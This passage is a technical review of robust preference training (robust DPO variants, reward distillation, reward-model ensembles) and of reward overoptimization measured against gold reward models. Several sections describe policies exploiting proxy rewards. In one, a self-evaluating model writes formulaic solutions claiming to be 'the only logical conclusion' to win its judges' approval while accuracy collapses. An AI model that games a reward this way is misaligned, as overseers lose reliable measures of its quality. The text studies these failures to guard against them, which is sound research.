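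Every label in these training sets agrees with the judge in the final test. The alteration lies entirely in which pairs the sets contain, which makes it a shift in response pairs. It is also a shift that reweighting could undo. A total-variation ball of radius 0.41 around the set with 20% longer winners contains a mixture with 61%, and a model that has learned to prefer short summaries would have its highest losses on just the pairs that need more weight. Robust DPO would have been a natural competitor here, but the only baselines were DPO and IPO. The team compared them with four methods of its own:

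- d-DPO distils one reward model trained on the biased set.
- p-DPO is pessimistic DPO, with no reward model.
- dp-DPO distils one reward model and adds the KL term.
- e-DPO distils five reward models with the KL term. Each member learns from a subset of the biased data in which the longer summary wins 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time.

All policies and reward models started from PaLM-2-XS, a small Google language model. Where longer summaries won half the time or less, the three distillation methods scored higher than DPO and IPO (p < 0.01), and e-DPO was generally the best. These settings are harder because the oracle favors longer summaries. Where longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, plain d-DPO was best and again significantly better than DPO and IPO. Pessimistic DPO did no better than the distillation methods, so most of the gain comes from the reward model rather than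 the KL term. Fisch and colleagues plot these scores with error bars for the finite sample. They saw little effect of the random seed in pilot runs but did not check this across all methods.

Without a deliberate shift, the gains over DPO nearly disappear. On Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness comparisons, with Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra as judge, e-DPO beat the fine-tuned starting model 65.8% of the time and DPO beat it 64.2% of the time. In direct matches against DPO, e-DPO won 49.7% of the time and lost 46.9%, while d-DPO won and lost 48.2% each.

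The d-DPO result is the most relevant to the choice between routes. Its reward model learned from the same biased pairs as DPO, yet the policy that copied the reward model did better than the policy that learned from the labels. Under ideal conditions the two would be equal. Fisch and colleagues note that any reward model with real-valued scores implies finite margins, but that alone cannot explain the gap, because an unrestricted reward model can also keep lowering its loss by enlarging its margins. More likely, the reward model stopped at moderate margins, or it generalized better than the policy's implied reward, as earlier studies they cite have found. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. It also does not include reinforcement learning against the same reward model, which would show whether the second stage of the two-stage route helps or hurts.

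### Choosing the family

Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that the family of reward models is hard to choose. A family that is too small may contain no good approximation to the true reward, but if it is too rich, every departure from the reference policy scores poorly under some member, so the policy hardly changes. They recommend the smallest family that contains a reasonable approximation, but checking this requires knowing the true reward.

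The experimenters knew that the shift was in length, so they built the family from members with different length biases. One member learned from data in which the longer summary wins 60% of the time, close to the 61% in the unselected data. When the biased data favoured short summaries, the policy escaped the shift by mostly matching members trained with the opposite bias. An ensemble of checkpoints from one reward model's training, which required no knowledge of the shift, gave no gain.

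To correct a bias toward flattery or a confident tone, the developers would first have to suspect it, then measure it in every pair. Two attributes with five levels each would take 25 reward models. The corrective members also train on little data. If the longer summary wins in 20% of 30,000 pairs, it wins in 6,000, so a subset where it wins 80% of the time can have at most 7,500 pairs.

The tuning conditions were also favourable. The team chose β on validation prompts for each method and each level of bias, and the plots of that search show the oracle's reward. The best β for the DPO variants changed with the bias. A developer who does not know what users will want has no oracle to tune against, though the baselines had the same advantage.

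### Robust DPO under altered preferences

The methods in the table change the DPO loss itself. Scores are percentages on different tests, so only scores in the same row are comparable. For DPO-PRO, Kim and colleagues' method, the table shows the score for the best of three radii.

| Method | What may shift in its ambiguity set | Test | Plain DPO | Robust version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLDPO | Prompts, response pairs and labels together | Mean of six benchmark tasks, 3B model | 33.0 | 38.7 |
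| WDPO | Prompts, response pairs and labels together | Mean of six benchmark tasks, 3B model | 33.0 | 34.0 |
| Dr. DPO | Prompts, response pairs and labels together | Win rate, 40% of labels flipped | 49.0 | 61.7 |
| DPO-PRO | Labels | Win rate, labels mixed with 30% reversed | 28.2 | 27.8 |
| DPO-PRO | Labels | Win rate, labels mixed with 60% reversed | 21.8 | 24.1 |

KLDPO and WDPO are Xu and colleagues' KL and Wasserstein versions of robust DPO. WDPO approximates the worst case by penalizing how steeply the loss changes with the input. KLDPO weights each comparison in proportion to e^{loss/τ}. For the 3B model they set τ to 0.005, so increasing a comparison's loss by 0.05 multiplies its weight by about 22,000, and training comes close to using only the comparison with the highest loss in each batch.

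In their clearest test of a shift, GPT-2, a small model, learned from labels based on a reward that mostly favoured text expressing fear, and was then scored with rewards that increasingly favoured anger. DPO did best when the test reward was close to the training reward and got worse as the two diverged, while both robust versions stayed roughly level and scored higher under the shift. In a second test, Llama models with one billion parameters learned from pairs of objectives such as truthfulness and complexity. Both robust versions scored higher than DPO on all five test objectives, including three that no training label reflected. But a policy that had moved less from the reference would also look steadier when the objective changes, so these results need to be checked at equal KL divergence.

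The benchmark gains in the table come from tests with no designed shift in preferences, and they are uneven. On the 8B model, replacing DPO with KLDPO at τ = 0.01 raises instruction following from 62 to 75 and mathematics from 3 to 22, but lowers multistep reasoning from 44 to 36. With DPO, the 8B model does worse at mathematics than the 1B model, which scores 6 to 8 depending on how long it trains. Ordinary DPO therefore probably damaged the larger model, and at least part of KLDPO's gain may come from avoiding that damage. The comparison doesn't include the models' scores before preference training, which would settle this.

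Wu and colleagues flipped 10% to 40% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. At 40%, preference accuracy was 55.2% for DPO and 58.8% for Dr. DPO. But Dr. DPO was already 2.6 points ahead with no added flips, so most of its advantage does not come from resisting them. Wu and colleagues attribute this lead to labels that were already wrong in the original data. Dr. DPO's win rate, judged by GPT-4, rose from 56.7% with no added flips to 61.7% with 40% of labels flipped. Extra errors should not improve the responses, so some of the 12.7-point lead over DPO in the table may come from luck, or from an effect of the noise on training that has little to do with finding wrong labels.

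At its default setting, Dr. DPO maximizes the average probability that the model gives to the labels, whereas DPO maximizes the average logarithm of that probability. If raters split 70/30 on a pair, an unrestricted model trained with Dr. DPO gives the majority's choice a probability of 100%. At a milder setting, with the method's weighting parameter at 2 instead of 1, the implied probability is 84%. Favoring the majority this strongly is right if the 30% are misclicks, but wrong if they reflect different tastes. Experiments that flip labels at random only simulate misclicks, so they cannot show the harm of overriding real disagreement.

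Kim and colleagues mixed a reward model's preference probabilities with the reversed probabilities and gave the mixture to DPO-PRO as soft labels. DPO-PRO leads with no noise (32.6% against 29.8% for DPO) and with 60% reversed, but with 30% reversed, DPO and Dr. DPO are ahead of DPO-PRO at all three radii. This contradicts the paper's claim that DPO-PRO outperforms the baselines at every noise level on metrics based on the reward model.

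The 60% setting is unusual because it reverses the majority preference. A pair on which 90% of raters favour A gets a training share of 42% for A, and every training share lies between 40% and 60%. At DPO-PRO's largest radius, 0.1, the worst case for each pair then reaches past an even split, so the margins shrink to zero and the exact solution is the reference policy. DPO-PRO wins in this setting because it learns almost nothing from the misleading data. This protection is useful, but a developer with data this bad would do equally well by skipping preference training.

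Kim and colleagues also had an 8B model write reward functions for a health programme that allocates phone calls to mothers. With clean labels, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons with the dataset's own functions and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With 30% of the labels reversed, DPO won 45.0% and DPO-PRO won 63.9%. As with Dr. DPO, it is hard to see why noise would help DPO-PRO so much, and repeated runs would show how much of the change is chance.

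TPO, by Jian and Yang, uses separate balls for user groups, prompts and labels, each with its own radius. In the prompt ball, the adversary perturbs the prompt's numerical representation. For a pair with one label and a margin m > 0, a label ball of radius ρ adds ρ·m to the loss. The loss is then smallest at m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), so a radius of 0.1 caps the margin at about 2.2. DPO-PRO's ball shrinks to a point when a pair has one label, but TPO's label ball still protects such pairs.

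Jian and Yang also compare only direct methods, and report that theirs performs as well as or better than standard and robust DPO under several kinds of shift. Their convergence bound depends on the size of the smallest group. Other factors being equal, the error bound for a group of 500 comparisons is twice that for a group of 8,000, so the guarantee is weakest for the users who most need protection. The method also requires data that record each comparison's group.

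### The missing two-stage runs

Robust methods also exist for reward modeling, the first stage of the other route. Kim and colleagues mention one by Bukharin and colleagues (2024) for corrupted feedback, which assumes Bradley–Terry labels with noise added to the reward margin. A simple way to fit such a model is to add an adjustable offset to each comparison's margin and penalize it by λ per unit. When the reward model strongly disagrees with a label, the offset absorbs part of the disagreement, so the size of the loss gradient with respect to the margin never exceeds λ. With λ = 0.2, a comparison with a margin of −2 has a gradient of size 0.2 instead of 0.88. KLDPO would instead give that comparison extra weight. The offset works equally well with DPO's margin, so an experiment comparing the two routes would have to use it in both.

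Some other work on the two-stage approach builds a confidence set of rewards and optimizes a policy against the worst of them. Other work uses DRO to adapt the reward model's loss but does not target distribution shift. In the side-by-side study, Mandal and colleagues trained reward models against an ambiguity set and then optimized policies, but they altered the training data only by leaving out whole component datasets.

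A modest extension of the length experiment would train one set of policies with PPO against d-DPO's reward model, using the same β and the same biased data. The difference between PPO and d-DPO would measure the effect of scoring newly generated responses, while the difference between d-DPO and DPO already measures the effect of having a reward model. PPO could do better because it gets feedback on what the policy now writes, or worse because it would find the responses on which a length-biased reward model is most wrong. Reporting only the best β for each method would hide much of the potential harm, so the runs should cover the whole range of β, including values small enough for the policy to exploit the reward model's errors.

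## Reward-model ensembles and penalties tested against a held-out reward

A reward model can rank held-out comparisons well and still lead to a bad policy, so it should also be tested by training a policy against it and measuring the quality of the answers. Several teams have tested ensembles and penalties this way, scoring the answers with a gold reward model. In 2023 tests, ensembles usually beat a single reward model of the same kind. In a 2026 benchmark, they scored below plain PPO, probably because their members were weaker than the single reward model they were compared with. All of these tests use a separate reward model, but none of the reward models was trained with DRO on the comparisons.

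### How the test works

Gao and colleagues ran the original gold-model experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. A policy already fine-tuned on example answers generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model always labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, with a tenth reserved for validation. They trained a proxy on the comparisons, then optimized the policy against it with either PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They tracked the proxy score, the gold score and the KL divergence from the initial policy.

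They centred both scores on the initial policy's average and adjusted their scales, so that the two curves were comparable. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where a and b are fitted constants. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning the fall is slower, and the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, a larger proxy helps by lowering b, which moves the peak further out. More comparisons help too, but proxies trained on fewer than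 about 2,000 did little better than chance. Aouad and colleagues point out that this work found no explicit law for the size of the dataset.

In one experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty. The penalty changed how far PPO moved the policy, but not the gold score at a given KL divergence, so it acted like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on their settings, and they left the penalty out of all their other runs.

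They also show that independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus such noise, and the gold score is also normally distributed with the same variance as the noise. Selecting responses with higher proxy scores then raises the gold score by half as much as the proxy score, and never lowers it. The observed decline must come from noise of a different shape or from other errors, such as those that grow as the policy moves away from the responses the proxy learned from.

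KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing different optimizers. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, PPO used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, although the two looked much more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score. A safeguard that changes how the policy moves can therefore look better or worse on a KL plot for reasons unrelated to reward errors.

### Ensembles that share a pretrained model

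Coste and colleagues repeated this design with open models and tested the three ensemble rules from the theory of reward errors: the mean score, the lowest score, and the mean minus a variance penalty. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model, trained on human preferences, had 7 billion. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same 46,000 labelled pairs. In half of the tests, the team flipped 25% of the labels to match roughly how often human annotators disagree.

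With best-of-n sampling and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, ensembles that used the lowest member's score or penalized variance among members showed no overoptimization. Averaging the members' scores led to overoptimization when labels were noisy, probably because every member learned from the same flipped labels. All three methods ended with gold scores up to about 30% above those of the average single reward model with clean labels, and up to about 75% above with noisy labels.

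PPO was a harder test. Without a KL penalty, the lowest-member and variance-penalized ensembles ended with higher scores than the other methods but still overoptimized. Adding a small penalty (β = 0.01) stopped the overoptimization with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model with noisy labels needed a penalty twenty times as strong, which lowered the final score considerably. This fits the early-stopping account of the penalty, in which a strong penalty avoids the decline in score by keeping the policy near its start. An ensemble lets the policy move further before the decline begins.

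These percentages compare scores at the end of a fixed budget, when a single reward model may already be past its peak. A developer who stopped each run at its best point would see a smaller advantage. The two rules that did not overoptimize under best-of-n sampling had their best scores at the end, so stopping earlier can only help the single reward models they were compared with.

### Members with different pretraining

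The members of those ensembles all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether this limits what an ensemble can do. They pretrained five T5 models (a Google language model family) at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in the random seed, which determined their starting values and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that agree with their source. The first two used human comparisons, and the third used human labels of whether one text follows from another.

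For each task and model size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. However, they disagreed about which new responses were best. On the first two tasks, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different best responses out of 16 more than half the time, at every size. When one reward model picked a response, models with the same pretraining seed scored it higher than models with a different seed did. Reinforcement learning increased these disagreements, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

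Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models that differed either in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed. The pretraining-seed ensembles did better, and both kinds beat single reward models. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble was generally worse than using the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation. Arbitrary offsets in the members' scores can make the lowest-score rule useless, so the team kept the scores comparable by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair toward zero.

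In both kinds of ensemble, all the members still shared some errors. Policies tuned for factual agreement wrote summaries that were too short, and policies tuned for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Assistants tuned for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. In one example, all the reward models gave a high score to a long reply that did not answer the question. Different pretraining seeds cannot be expected to remove such errors if they come from the human comparisons that all the members learn from.

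### A 2026 benchmark with the opposite result

Wang and colleagues compared their regret method with the older protections using the same setup for each. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and the prompts came from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. The single proxy had 184 million parameters. They ran five seeds per method, with no explicit KL penalty. The baselines included PPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which draws several responses to each prompt (here 16) and rewards each one based on its score relative to the group's average.

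The table gives the highest average gold score each method reached during training, measured as improvement over the initial policy.

| Method | Reward used in training | Peak gold reward | KL at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Single proxy | 1.20 | 27 |
| GRPO | Single proxy | 1.27 | 39 |
| Ensemble mean | Five smaller reward models | 0.94 | 33 |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | Five smaller reward models | 1.00 | 36 |
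| BSPO | Single proxy, with a penalty for poorly supported responses | 0.96 | 42 |
| InfoRM | Single proxy minus an information-based penalty | 0.87 | 45 |
| Worst-case value | Single proxy with a correction for value | 0.79 | 33 |
| Worst-case regret, bonus to one response | Single proxy with a correction for regret | 1.17 | 29 |
| Worst-case regret, shared bonus and growing radius | Single proxy with a correction for regret | 1.43 | 32 |

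The worst-case rows use ambiguity sets of rewards, so the 0.79 is not evidence about reward models trained with DRO on comparisons. All five older protections, including both ensembles, scored below both unprotected methods. The five protections use very different mechanisms, so the pattern suggests that something in the setup put them all at a disadvantage.

### Why the ensembles fell behind

The setups of the 2023 tests by Coste and colleagues and this benchmark differ in several ways:

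| | Pythia tests, 2023 | Qwen benchmark, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | Same kind as the ensemble members | 184 million parameters, already a finished reward model before further training |
| Ensemble members | Five copies with different fine-tuning seeds | Five smaller general-purpose encoders |
| Label noise | None, or 25% of labels flipped | None |
| KL penalty | Several strengths, with the best reported for each method | None |
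| Reported score | End of a fixed budget | Peak during training |
| Weight on the variance penalty | 0.5 for best-of-n, the best value found | 1.0 |

The first two rows probably matter most. The single proxy began as an OpenAssistant reward model that agreed with the gold model on 73.6% of response pairs. Wang and colleagues raised this to 85.7% by training it on 20,000 pairs labelled by the gold model. The ensemble members were small or compressed language encoders, each less than half the proxy's size. Each made one pass over the same labelled pairs, with no earlier reward-model training. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the members agreed with the gold model, but it was probably less often than the proxy did. Averaging can cancel weak members' errors but can't add knowledge that they all lack. Coste and colleagues compared an ensemble with its own members, whereas this benchmark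 compared one with a single model that was probably better.

A lack of diversity is an unlikely explanation. The five encoders had different architectures and came from different pretraining runs, so they differed more than the models in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, where varying the random seed helped.

Leaving out the KL penalty would not by itself push an ensemble below PPO, because two of the 2023 ensembles finished ahead of single reward models without one, although they still overoptimized. The absence of label noise is a better candidate, since the 2023 gains were more than twice as large with noisy labels. But it cannot explain the whole reversal either, because the 2023 ensembles also beat single reward models with clean labels.

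Comparing runs by their peak scores, such as PPO's 1.20, also ignores the benefit of preventing the decline after the peak. This makes unprotected methods look better than they would in practice, because stopping a run at its peak requires a gold model to identify that point.

The baselines also got little tuning. Wang and colleagues fixed the weight on the variance penalty at 1.0 and report no search over it, whereas Coste and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best for best-of-n sampling, though many values worked. A suitable weight depends on the scale of the scores, and the benchmark standardized each member's scores using running averages. This would not remove a member's offset on a particular prompt, so some of the penalty may fall on the wrong responses. Wang and colleagues also implemented a lowest-member ensemble but report no score for it.

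Two more experiments would settle most of this. One would run GRPO with each of the five small encoders alone, to test whether the ensemble beats its members. The other would use an ensemble of five 184-million-parameter proxies trained with different seeds, to test whether it beats a single one. Until then, the benchmark supports only the narrower conclusion that a few weak reward models do not match one better model.

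How much any protection can help also depends on the quality of the proxy. Wang and colleagues repeated the benchmark with the untrained proxy, at 73.6% agreement, and with a larger proxy, at 95.2%. Overoptimization was strongest with the weakest proxy, and all the methods performed similarly with the best one. At 85.7%, the proxy is wrong on about one in seven of the fixed test pairs, but its error rate on the answers the policy writes late in training is unknown.

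### How much the regret result supports

The worst-case regret method has the best score in the table, 1.43, but the comparison favours it in several ways. Wang and colleagues tuned its settings using the gold model's scores on held-out prompts. For the winning variant alone, they tried five strengths for the growing radius and four values for a smoothing temperature. They report no comparable search for the baselines. The worst-case value method had a fixed radius, while the winning variant increased its radius as the policy moved away from the reference. Each peak score is also the best of about 60 evaluations on 512 prompts, and the table has no measure of spread, though the plotted curves do.

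The correction may also be too small in practice to affect training. In each group of 16 responses, the method adds a bonus to each response's proxy score before computing its advantage. If all 16 are equally probable and the radius is 40, the bonuses average 2.5 and vary with the proxy score, so they change which responses training favours. But the formula divides by each response's share of the group's total probability, and those shares are usually very unequal. Two 100-token responses whose log-probabilities differ by an average of 0.1 per token differ in probability by a factor of about 22,000. If one response is that much less likely than the other 15 and all proxy scores are equal, no bonus in the group exceeds 0.002. Even a radius of 320, about what the growing-radius rule gives at the peak, raises the largest bonus only to about 0.016.

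If the code follows the published formula, the corrected rewards are nearly the same as plain GRPO's, and the lead of 1.43 over 1.27 must have another cause, such as tuning or chance. The code may rescale the probabilities in a way the formula omits.

The simpler regret variant instead gives the whole bonus to the response whose proxy score is highest after subtracting the radius times that response's share of the group's probability. At a radius of 40, the bonus is far larger than typical differences in proxy score. After GRPO's normalization, the chosen response has an advantage of about 3.9 and the other 15 each have about −0.26, almost regardless of their scores, so training imitates one response per prompt. This variant reached 1.17, slightly below plain PPO, so the regret criterion alone did not help.

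### Several evaluators, the same collapse

The strongest recent evidence against relying on a group of judges is *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. Instead of a trained reward model, the current version of the policy evaluated its own solutions. It read each solution and was asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log-probability of "Yes". The known answers were used only to measure accuracy, which rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost as fast as with a reward based on the true answers.

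When Rentschler and Roberts continued training well past that point, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic, and many included the claim that the answer was the only logical conclusion or repeated the final answer many times. The researchers attribute this to the evaluator's tendency to agree.

They then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators: the policy itself, a Llama model, a SmolLM model and a Mistral model. The reward curve became smoother, but the same late collapse followed. Averaging log-probabilities is stricter than averaging probabilities. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and one gives it 0.01, the average log-probability corresponds to a probability of about 0.31, whereas the plain average is 0.75. A wrong solution therefore needs a high "Yes" probability from nearly all the evaluators to earn a high reward,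 and the policy still learned to write such solutions. The evaluators came from at least three developers, so their different origins did not prevent the shared weakness.

A small amount of true information worked much better. When Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer into 10% of the evaluators' prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it fell only slightly. The logarithm may partly explain this. An evaluator that knows the right answer might give a wrong solution a "Yes" probability of 0.001, which lowers the reward by 6.9, while raising the probability from 0.90 to 0.99 adds only 0.1. A few such prompts can then outweigh many where the evaluators are easily fooled. The fix requires questions with checkable answers, so it would be harder to apply to tone or helpfulness.

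Afrin and Shihab measured how much independent information a group of judges provides. In one test with small models, averaging four judges reduced error variance only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent judges would. The average correlation between the judges' errors was about 0.56, and at that correlation no number of judges would reduce the variance more than 1.8 independent ones would. The test may understate the judges' independence, because any noise in the held-out judge used as a reference counts as shared error.

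In another test, they drew 32 answers to each GSM8K problem from a model with 360 million parameters and let groups of up to five judges choose one. Only about 3% of the answers were right. Choosing by the mean score of all five judges gave a right answer on 10.0% of the 120 test problems, against 7.5% for the best single judge. Taking the lowest score, subtracting an uncertainty penalty and weighting judges by their error correlations each gave 10.8%, one problem more than the mean. At least one of the 32 answers was right for 36.7% of the problems, and the mean selected a right answer in only about a quarter of those cases. Averaged over all possible groups, five judges beat one by 2.8 percentage points, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Adding judges reduced the overstatement of the selected answer's score much more clearly than it improved the answer, so it is useful for monitoring but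 does less for answer quality.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues' theorem on averaging does not apply when evaluators are wrong in the same direction, as they often were in these experiments.

### What a gold model can and cannot show

A gold model is useful for comparing protections such as ensembles and penalties because it makes measuring quality throughout training affordable and lets experimenters know exactly what the proxy was supposed to learn. If the gold score falls, they can attribute the fall to the proxy or the optimizer rather than to a change in what people want.

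But a gold model also makes errors. Eisenstein and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter T5 as their main judge. It matched the human choice on 79.5% of the summarization comparisons and 71.5% of the helpfulness comparisons. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from inconsistency among the annotators, but the rest is model error, which a policy may learn to exploit. The judge was also trained on the same comparisons as the smaller reward models, so the team checked its judgments with PaLM-2-Large, a Google model that was not trained on them.

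If the gold model and the proxy share an error, exploiting it raises both scores and looks like real improvement, so the test can understate the overoptimization people would experience. The risk is higher when the two models are similar. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, both were versions of the same encoder, DeBERTa-v3, and the gold model was trained on the dataset that supplied the prompts. They also report the gap between proxy and gold scores as a sign of overoptimization, but they centred the scores without putting them on the same scale. PPO's proxy gain of 2.35 and gold gain of 1.20 at its peak therefore do not mean that half the gain was illusory.

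Different gold models can also disagree about which answers are better. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out judges from different model families. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on GSM8K but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the judges tended to rank answers in opposite orders. On such prompts, the choice of gold model could decide which protection appears to work. Reporting results under two unrelated judges, or having people check a sample, would show when this happens.

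Disagreement in these tests is also simpler than among people, because the labels are either consistent or flipped at random. Real annotators differ in systematic ways, for example over how long or how cautious an answer should be, and one gold score cannot represent two groups who want different things. In most of these experiments, the same model labels the data and scores the policy, so preferences never change between training and testing. The experiments therefore measure protection against errors in the reward model, which ensembles are meant to provide, but not against a change in users, which is the purpose of DRO on comparisons. Testing both would take two gold models with known differences in the preferences they reward, one to label the comparisons and the other to score the trained policy, much as Xu and colleagues did for robust DPO with rewards for fear and anger.

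## Direct and mixed training under continued optimization

The tests with gold models all involved a separate reward model that the policy could exploit. DPO has no separate reward model, but the policy's quality still rises and then falls as training moves it away from the reference. DRO does not clearly prevent this decline, and protection gained in a DPO stage can disappear if reinforcement learning follows.

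### Overoptimization without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They trained with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a loss that stops pushing a pair apart once its margin reaches 1, using seven values of β for each and one pass over the data. They used GPT-4 instead of a gold reward model to judge how often a model's summary beat the one in the dataset on 256 held-out posts, and plotted this win rate against the KL divergence from the reference policy.

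With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Runs with a weak penalty did best after about a quarter of the data, so the decline began before the model had seen any comparison twice. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference and declined almost immediately. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin, was less prone to this decline and showed little or none with the largest model.

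The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fits these win rates well, but the curve shape they found for best-of-n sampling fits about equally well, so the data do not show which kind of optimizer DPO resembles. With 256 prompts, each win rate also has a standard error of about 3 points.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to responses that were never compared, because the loss does not determine their probability. To illustrate this, they trained a small recurrent network to make three successive choices among three options, using one comparison between two of the 27 possible paths. Under all three losses, much of the probability moved to paths outside that comparison, and repeated DPO runs distributed it differently.

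Their appendix adds an explanation for the effect of β. A language model writes one word at a time, so the implied value of a partial response depends on the implied values of its possible next words. Suppose the reference policy gives one next word a probability of 1%, and the model wrongly values it at 1 and all the others at 0. The value of the partial response is then β log(0.99 + 0.01e^{1/β}), which is 0.02 at β = 1 and 0.54 at β = 0.1. An error on a rare word therefore raises the value of the partial responses leading up to it much more when β is small.

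### Why the penalty weakens

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) cites experiments by Tang and colleagues in which both offline and online methods overoptimized, but offline methods declined more. Online methods here sample from the current policy and include the two-stage route. Tang and colleagues found that gaps in the offline data did not convincingly explain the difference. This suggests that missing responses are not the whole explanation, though KL divergence is an imperfect measure for comparing different optimizers.

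Nguyen and colleagues look instead at the penalty hidden in the DPO loss. Let s be the amount by which training has shifted the log-odds between the two responses in a comparison. Near the start of training, where s is small,

$$-\log\sigma(\beta s)\approx \log 2-\frac{\beta}{2}\,s+\frac{\beta^2}{8}\,s^2$$

The middle term raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the last, squared term penalizes the shift. If the pairs come from the current policy, the gradient of the squared term points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL penalty. In ordinary DPO the pairs come from the reference policy, so this holds only while the current policy is close to the reference.

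Their example has four responses with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and rewards 0.5, 1, 0 and 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the second response about 97% of the time, but 81% of pairs drawn from the reference policy don't contain it. The squared term therefore carries little information about the response that the policy almost always gives. At very small β, its gradient can even point away from the KL penalty's gradient.

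Their remedy multiplies the loss on each comparison by the two responses' probability ratios, π/π_ref, and limits the weight to keep it from becoming extreme. They report that this reduces overoptimization, especially at small β, and works better than other methods designed to reduce it. It probably works partly by slowing training on pairs whose responses have become unlikely. If training has made both responses in a pair 100 times less likely, the pair's weight falls to 1/10,000 and it nearly stops affecting the policy. The abstract describes a cap on the weights, but the printed formula sets a floor, which would let such pairs keep a small effect.

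### Robust DPO has not faced the same test

No published experiment seems to measure how quality changes with KL divergence when DPO is trained for the worst case in a ball of data distributions. Kim and colleagues motivate their method partly by DPO's tendency to overfit, but the robust DPO results so far compare methods at chosen settings, under altered labels or on fixed pairs. In these comparisons, a policy can look robust just because training changed it less.

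The IPO results are some indirect evidence in favour of robust DPO. Like IPO, the label ball of Jian and Yang gives each pair a finite best margin, so it might delay the decline in a similar way. At β = 0.1 and a radius of 0.1, however, the policy can still shift a pair's log-odds by 22 before reaching that margin.

Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between a DPO model's win rate and either its loss or its accuracy at ranking pairs. IPO models showed a weak relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Low loss, which DRO aims to preserve, and high accuracy, which Mandal and colleagues measured, are therefore not enough to establish a high win rate.

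The closest method with a relevant test is χPO, which *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) compares with DPO on the Reddit summaries. χPO is pessimistic, but it does not train against a worst case over data distributions. DPO's implied reward for a response depends on log z, where z is the response's probability ratio π/π_ref, while χPO uses log z + z. Making a preferred response ten times as likely as under π_ref therefore adds 11.3 to the margin (before multiplying by β), compared with 2.3 in DPO, so the policy reaches a given margin with a much smaller increase in probability.

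According to *SquareχPO* (2025), DPO's guarantee requires data that cover the responses of every policy under consideration, while χPO's requires coverage of only one good policy. But neither method determines the probability of an entirely unseen response.

### Robust regression to relative rewards

Some methods combine the two routes by fitting the policy to reward differences on responses it has just written. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, add DRO to one such method, called REBEL. In each round t, the current policy π_t writes two responses to each prompt, a reward model or another given scorer rates them, and the next policy minimizes the average of

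$$\ell_t=\left(\frac1\eta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_1\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_t(y_2\mid x)}\right]-\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big]\right)^2$$

where η is a step size. This is close to reward distillation, except that the responses are new and the reference is the policy from the previous round. The squared loss avoids PPO's extra network for predicting scores and its limits on the size of updates. But the penalty keeps the policy near its last version and not near its starting point, so drift can accumulate. With exact updates and a fixed reward, T rounds give the same policy as a single optimization against the original reference at β = 1/(Tη).

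The robust versions minimize the worst-case expected loss over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-squared ball around each round's data. In practice, the Wasserstein version uses the same kind of penalty as WDPO, and the KL version uses the same e^{loss/τ} weights as KLDPO. The chi-squared version ignores pairs whose loss is below a threshold and weights the others by how far their loss exceeds it.

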